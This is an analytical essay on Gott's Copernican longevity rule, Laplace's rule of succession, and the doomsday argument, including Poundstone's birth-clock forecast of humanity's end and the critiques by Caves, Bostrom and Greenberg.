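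The philosopher Elliott Sober would make no forecast for either geyser. He writes that if you have no data, you should go and get some. Monton and Kierland answer that data are sometimes out of reach, and that a forecast is still useful while you wait for them. But they admit that real forecasters usually know too much for Jaynes's proof to apply. They would start from a different prior for a marriage that began a minute ago, or for a person. With the prior for a person, older adults have shorter expected futures. They think Caves is uharitable to read Gott's rule as universal, because Gott tells people to prefer data when they have them. But they also point out that Gott ignores this advice when he invites readers to forecast their own relationships.

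### How little Gott needed to know about dogs

Gott says he uses the Jeffreys prior because he does not know the scale of a problem, not because he thinks it has none. This is reasonable for geysers on an unfamiliar planet, but it does not justify using the prior for the dogs, because he quoted their record lifespan himself.

That fact alone would have been reason enough for Gott to turn down the bet. His forecast gives a dog of exactly ten a 1/2 chance of reaching 20. Ruling out lifetimes beyond 30 years, slightly more than the record, lowers that chance to 1/4. At Caves's odds, Gott should then expect to lose $250 on the dog, and more on an older one. He would not need statistics on breeds or average lifespans, which would make the bet look even worse.

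The same calculation largely answers Buch's complaint about infinite totals. A cut-off makes the total for longer lifetimes finite, and a very distant one hardly changes the forecast. If the limit were 1,000 years instead of 30, the ten-year-old dog's chance of reaching 20 would be 49.5%. The cut-off changes the forecast substantially when something has already lived a large fraction of its maximum lifetime, as all six dogs had.

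Caves's main result therefore stands. Once the age is known, not being at a special moment justifies a forecast only if the forecaster also has a suitable prior. Someone who knows of no time scale can use the Jeffreys prior, but most people have some idea how long dogs live and how long marriages and Broadway musicals last.

### Five thousand years of sunrises

A version of Gott's formula that counts events instead of years long predates his work. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen before. His answer, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), is now called the rule of succession.

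Laplace supposes that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of rising on any given day. Before seeing any sunrises, he treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. If *p* is the true chance, the probability of *n* sunrises in a row is *pⁿ*, so a long unbroken record counts heavily against all but the highest values. To get the chance of one more sunrise, average *p* over the values that remain, giving each a weight of *pⁿ*:

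**P(one more sunrise) = ∫*pⁿ*⁺¹ d*p* / ∫*pⁿ* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)**

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a longer run, apply the rule repeatedly, as Epoch AI's *A time invariant version of Laplace's rule* describes. The chance of the second sunrise is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), that of the third is (*n* + 3)/(*n* + 4), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels:

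**P(*m* more sunrises) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)**

If the future run is *Y* times as long as the past one, then *m* = *Yn*. When *n* is large, the extra 1s are negligible and the formula approaches 1/(1 + *Y*), which is Gott's rule. Ronald Pisaturo points out the equivalence in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, where he calls Gott's arguments flawed but finds this conclusion plausible. The two rules differ noticeably only for short records. After a single sunrise, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another, while Gott's gives something one day old a 1/2 chance of lasting one more day.

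Laplace put the start of recorded history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, in the past. He concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to one on the next sunrise. The same reasoning gives less reassuring odds for longer forecasts.

| Further period | Chance that the sun rises every day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.99995% |
| 1 year | 99.98% |
| 100 years | 98% |
| 5,000 years | 50% |
| 45,000 years | 10% |
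| 195,000 years | 2.5% |

A 2% chance that the sun fails to rise at some point in the coming century would alarm anyone who believed it. Under the rule, no record, however long, can make a permanent pattern likely. As *m* grows without limit, the chance that the sun rises every time goes to zero, so the rule implies that the sunrises are certain to end. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this kind of result in 1918. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), philosophers saw it as a serious setback for Laplace's programme to justify induction by probability.

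Laplace did not believe the sunrise figure either. In the next sentence of the *Essay*, he says the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. Zabell complains that people who ridicule the calculation usually leave this sentence out. David Hume had already written in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Richard Price replied, in his appendix to Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay on probability, by imagining a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun return day after day. Price stressed that such calculations assume total ignorance of nature, and Laplace's figure likewise applies to someone who knows only the number of past sunrises.

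Even that person needs a prior, and critics from George Boole onwards attacked the uniform one. It implies that before the first observation the sun is as likely to stay down as to come up. Zabell argues that nobody can be quite so ignorant, because anyone who understands the words describing an event already knows something about it. With a long record, the choice of prior matters less for tomorrow's sunrise, but forecasts spanning thousands of years depend on how much probability the prior gives to extremely small daily risks. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over constant risks down to zero, which is the condition for the Lindy effect to take the form of Gott's rule.

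The logician Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief advocate in England, thought that the rule of succession gave minimum probabilities, which other knowledge could raise. This is true of the sun, but other knowledge can also lower the probability, as it does for an eleven-year-old dog that has woken up on about 4,000 mornings in a row. Laplace's rule gives the dog an even chance of waking up on the next 4,000, just as it gives the sun an even chance of rising for another 5,000 years. Anyone who knows what keeps dogs alive and what makes the sun rise will think the dog's chance much too high and the sun's much too low. A forecaster can't work out from the number of past successes alone whether to raise or lower the rule's estimate.

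Laplace's 5,000 years also cover only written history. The Earth has been turning in sunlight for about 4.5 billion years, and applying the same rule to that record gives even odds that it will continue for at least another 4.5 billion. Astronomers expect the Sun's hydrogen fuel to last about that long, but they base their estimate on the physics of stars.

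## How long humanity will last

Gott thinks his formula is most useful for the human race, because nobody has statistics on how long other intelligent species last. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, took the age of *Homo sapiens* as 200,000 years. Dividing and multiplying that by 39 gives a 95% chance that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Its total lifetime would then be between 205,000 and 8 million years.

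Gott points out that other species have had similar lifetimes. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000 and *Tyrannosaurus rex* 2.5 million, and mammal species average two million. In 2007 he also used the mammal figures alone to forecast that humanity would last another 50,000 to 7.4 million years, assuming that a mammal species is equally likely to die out in any year. He called the similarity to his Copernican range "sobering".

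Only the upper limits of the two forecasts agree. The mammal figures give a median of about 1.4 million more years, seven times Gott's 200,000, and a lower limit ten times his. A 1993 newspaper column, Science Musings' *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless*, questioned what the formula added, since palaeontologists already knew roughly how long species last. It also noted that estimates of our species' age ranged from 100,000 to 250,000 years, too wide a spread to justify a figure as exact as 5,100 years.

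### The case for settling space

Gott concluded that people should settle space soon. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so by his rule it would last between ten months and 1,248 more years. He fears that governments will stop paying for it before anyone has settled elsewhere, which would leave humanity exposed to whatever usually kills off mammals. By 2006 the programme was 45 years old and had even odds of lasting another 45 under the rule. Gott proposed using that time to establish a self-supporting colony of eight people on Mars. He estimated that the colony would need 501 tons of cargo on the Martian surface, and that NASA could deliver 2,146 tons if it launched as much weight in the next 45 years as in the previous 45.

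Gott uses the same principle to estimate the odds of settling another planet. You were born on the first planet to have people on it, which is like boarding tram number 1, so there is a 50% chance that people will settle at least one more. He gives settling the whole Galaxy one chance in a billion, because it would multiply the population by about a billion and put everyone alive now among the first billionth of all humans. He does not think it is beyond human ability, but says that "living things usually do not live up to their maximum potential".

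A space colony would protect people against any disaster confined to one planet, so the case for building one does not depend on Gott's formula. Gott uses the formula to argue for building it soon. That argument is weaker, because budgets and launch plans are better evidence about the future of spaceflight than the age of the space programme.

### The birth clock

Poundstone prefers a different forecast, and BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct* quotes his reasons. The human population has exploded in the past few thousand years, so a random member of the species is far more likely to live in a crowded period like the present than in a typical century of the past 200,000 years. Poundstone therefore measures humanity's age by the number of people born instead of in years. He imagines a list, in order of birth, of everyone who has ever lived or will live. If you are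 equally likely to be anywhere on the list, then however long it is, there is an even chance that you are in the first half and that at least as many people will be born after you as before you.

Demographers estimate that about 100 billion people have been born, and about 130 million more are born each year. At that rate, the next 100 billion births would take about 769 years, which Poundstone rounds to 760. So he gives even odds that humans will become extinct within about 760 years. In the book, he calls this a "birth-clock" prediction.

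The result varies with the inputs and confidence level. Assuming 117 billion births so far and 132 million a year, Scientific American gives a 50% chance that humanity will last another 295 to 2,659 years. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* gives an upper limit of 17,100 years at 95% confidence. That calculation excludes only the possibility that we are among the first 5% of humans. Gott's method excludes 2.5% at each end, which would raise the upper limit to about 35,000 years.

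Turning births into years also requires a guess about future birth rates. Poundstone credits the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen, who arrived at the doomsday argument independently, with pointing out that a sharp fall in births would postpone doomsday. At only a million births a year, the next 100 billion births would take 100,000 years. Poundstone finds it hard to be cheerful about this, because the cause might be a catastrophe that left only a handful of survivors. But births can also fall because people choose smaller families, as they already do in much of the world.

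Gott recommends a Mars colony as insurance, but when time is measured in births, the colony could bring the median date for humanity's end nearer. If settling Mars eventually doubled the number of births per year, the next 100 billion would take half as long. The formula predicts the total number of births and doesn't account for anything people do to raise it.

### Years or births?

The two clocks give very different forecasts. The birth figures here use Poundstone's inputs and a constant birth rate.

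| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Age so far | 200,000 years | 100 billion births |
| Median future | 200,000 years | 769 years |
| 95% range | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 20 to 30,000 years |
| Chance of extinction within 100 years | 0.05% | 11.5% |
| Chance of extinction within 1,000 years | 0.5% | 57% |

The medians differ by a factor of 260 because the current birth rate is 260 times the average over the past 200,000 years, which was about 500,000 births a year.

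Counting births instead of years can also make a prediction of early extinction look more reasonable. When Timothy Ferris asked his friends how long humans would last, most said either less than 200 years or more than ten million. Farnam Street quotes Gott's explanation that "people like to think they're living in special times". Under Gott's rule, those two answers have a combined chance of about 2% when counting years. When counting births, extinction within 200 years alone has a 21% chance.

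The temporal Copernican principle does not specify whether to count years or births, and you cannot be at a random point in both. The present can be ordinary by one measure and very unusual by the other. If this were a random year in the history of the species, the population would probably be tiny. The philosopher Mark Greenberg makes a similar point in the London Review of Books. Most English people live in towns, but if you pick a random square foot of England and find the nearest person, that person will probably live in the country. In the same way, picking a random time favours people who live when the population is low.

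Gott's own arguments support basing the forecast on births rather than calendar years. Some readers object that ours is a special age because it has space travel and genetic engineering. He answers that most people are born in centuries when the population is high, and that those centuries have many discoveries because there are many people to make them. This answer assumes that you are a random human, and if so, the calendar forecast is wrong. BroBible credits Gott with a 1993 range of 12 to 18,000 years, which is what counting births gives if about 60 billion people have been born.

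Poundstone is right, then, that anyone who reasons as a random human should not count calendar years. They could count births, but someone who reasons from a random moment of human experience would count years of life, which gives more weight to people who live longer. If the average person born so far lived for 30 years, humanity has had three trillion years of life, and a population of eight billion will add another three trillion in 375 years. The forecaster has to choose what to count before the formula can give an answer.

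### Who counts as human

The forecaster also has to decide whom to count. Scientific American asks why the count should leave out Neanderthals or intelligent aliens, and whether it would be doom if our descendants gradually stopped resembling us. Starting with the earliest members of our genus, two million years ago, would make the calendar forecast ten times as long. It would probably change the birth forecast much less, because early populations were small.

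Deciding where the list ends is a bigger problem. If it includes only *Homo sapiens*, it could end without anyone dying early, because the species evolved into another one. If it includes all descendants who can reason, its end would be a real extinction, but it is harder to say why the list should begin with *Homo sapiens*. Gott defines an intelligent species as one that can reason abstractly and ask how long it will last. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish when people first met the definition.

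Another objection is that someone who used the rule 100,000 years ago would have expected far too few people to follow. Defenders can accept this, because if everyone who ever lives makes the 95% forecast on the birth clock, 5% of them will be wrong, including the earliest people. So that failure doesn't refute the rule, but it also doesn't show whether people today are early too.

### Carter, Leslie and the size of the shift

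The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument before Gott, and the philosopher John Leslie became its main defender. Their version starts with an estimate of the actual risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, and adjusts it for the number of people born so far, but it does not produce a date.

Bostrom gives an example in *The Doomsday Argument*. Suppose that there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and that the evidence about risks gives the smaller total a 5% chance. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you are equally likely to have any place in the order of births, your chance of having exactly this one is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger, a difference of a factor of 1,000. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

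**P(200 billion in total) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98%**

The argument has turned a 5% risk into near-certainty, but the result still depends on the starting estimate. A starting risk of one in a thousand becomes 50%, and one in a million becomes 0.1%. Leslie therefore presents the argument as a reason to reduce the risks, for instance through nuclear disarmament and an asteroid warning system, since lowering the starting estimate also lowers the final one.

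Caves points out that a forecast from a known age needs a prior. For humanity, Gott uses a scale-free prior because he thinks any other would be speculation. Bostrom replies that we know a great deal that bears on human survival, so Gott's version fails by its own standard. We know about our weapons, our diseases and past asteroid impacts, even if we have never seen another intelligent species die out. Bostrom has the stronger argument, and Gott's own advice on using other data supports it.

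### Are you a random human?

Both versions assume that you can treat yourself as a random member of the human race, which Greenberg denies. He considers an urn that holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls. Drawing number 3 is good evidence that there are 10, but only if every ball had an equal chance of being drawn and number 3 was certain to be in the urn either way. If balls 11 to 100 were heavier and always sank out of reach, drawing number 3 would not be evidence of how many there were. Nobody drew you from all past and future humans. Anyone who considers the argument today is alive today, whether humanity ends in 2150 or lasts for millions of years, so Greenberg concludes that being alive now is no evidence for either.

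Defenders answer that the argument does not require anyone to have actually been picked at random. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. If you knew you were human but not when you were born, you would have some opinion about how likely an early place in the order of births was under each possible total number of humans. Learning your place should then change your mind about the total. It does not matter if you were never this ignorant, because the exercise only brings out what you already think. Greenberg doubts that you could have been born at another time, and if you could not, the exercise has no opinion to bring out.

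Another reply accepts the random draw but adds an assumption that cancels its effect. On the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that many people will exist, because more people means more chances to be one of them. In Bostrom's example, this makes a total of 200 trillion people a thousand times more likely relative to 200 billion. Learning that you are about the 60 billionth person reduces its relative likelihood by the same factor, so the risk of the smaller total returns to 5%. Caves's argument about known ages has the same structure, but nobody disputes its first step. The human version is harder to accept because it would let a philosopher become almost certain, without an experiment, of whichever theory of the universe implies the most observers.

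Scientific American also reports the objection that your place in the order of births cannot cause an asteroid strike or a war. This objection is weak because evidence for something doesn't have to cause it. If you draw a ticket with a low number from a drum, the number can be evidence that the drum holds few tickets, even though it didn't cause that.

Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but his reasons differ from the usual ones. He finds that the reasoning behind it gives bizarre results in other cases, and that a different account of how to reason about one's own place does not require anyone to accept the doomsday conclusion. Poundstone reports that Bostrom gives humanity about a 75% chance of long-term survival and rejects any shift towards early extinction. With the two totals in the example, accepting the shift would raise his estimate of the risk of early extinction from about 25%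 to 99.7%.

Philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, have continued to work on these questions. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, says the Carter–Leslie argument has a "crucial flaw" but constructs a successor without it. The new argument starts from the idea that we are unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever exist. If the present era really is a turning point in history, we therefore have reason to expect fewer people after it. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that the expected number of future lives is at least 100 trillion, even if people never leave the Earth. Under the birth clock, a future that large has about one chance in a thousand. But the expected number is an average, and Gott's rule makes that average infinite, so a vast expected future is compatible with a 50% chance of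 extinction within 769 years.

### Poundstone's verdict and the reviews

The physicist Eric Lerner called the doomsday argument "pseudo-science, a mere manipulation of numbers". Poundstone quotes him and admits that he once reacted similarly, because he thought a prediction must rest on data. The charge is too broad, since Carter and Leslie start from evidence about real dangers. It fits the 760-year figure better, because the only data behind that figure are two population statistics. Gott's successes with plays and governments don't justify the figure, since they come from long lists of similar things and there is only one human species to observe.

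Poundstone says Gott's version contains no error "given its modest assumptions". The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are less modest than he suggests. Two of them are that we are random humans and that we know nothing useful about how long humanity is likely to last. Greenberg and Bostrom each reject one of these.

Poundstone also argues that the forecast is less shocking than it sounds. Anyone who takes nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI seriously, he writes, may feel that a 50 percent chance of another 760 years "is pretty good!" He is surprised at how often people are relieved because 760 years is too far off to affect them or their great-grandchildren. But these dangers don't support the formula, because it doesn't take them into account. Someone who arrived at a 50 percent chance by studying the dangers, and who also accepted Leslie's reasoning, would have to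 lower that estimate.

Near the end of the book, Poundstone writes that a long future is possible despite the forecast, but that it may have to be "earned" by people being wiser, more careful and luckier than they have ever been.

Gott called the book "very interesting and definitive". Kirkus Reviews (2019) gave it a starred review and described its method as making an implausible statement and then producing evidence that it is true, "maybe". Leon enjoyed the book but thought it lacked focus. Leon also mentions one of its more unusual figures, William Wells, who thinks a post-apocalyptic future is more likely than total extinction. Poundstone had a similar outcome in mind when he explained Nielsen's caveat.

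Recent coverage treats the argument more as an unsolved puzzle than as a forecast. One of the Scientific American articles says that many scientists reject it, and the other says that its critics cannot agree on where it goes wrong. Popular accounts are less careful with the probabilities. RealClearBooks mentions estimates of our demise "in as little as 12 years". This is apparently the lower end of Gott's birth-clock range, and the rule gives humanity a 97.5% chance of lasting longer than that. BroBible's headline says an expert predicts that the human race will become extinct in the next 760 years, but the article quotes Poundstone saying that there is also a 50% chance that it won't.
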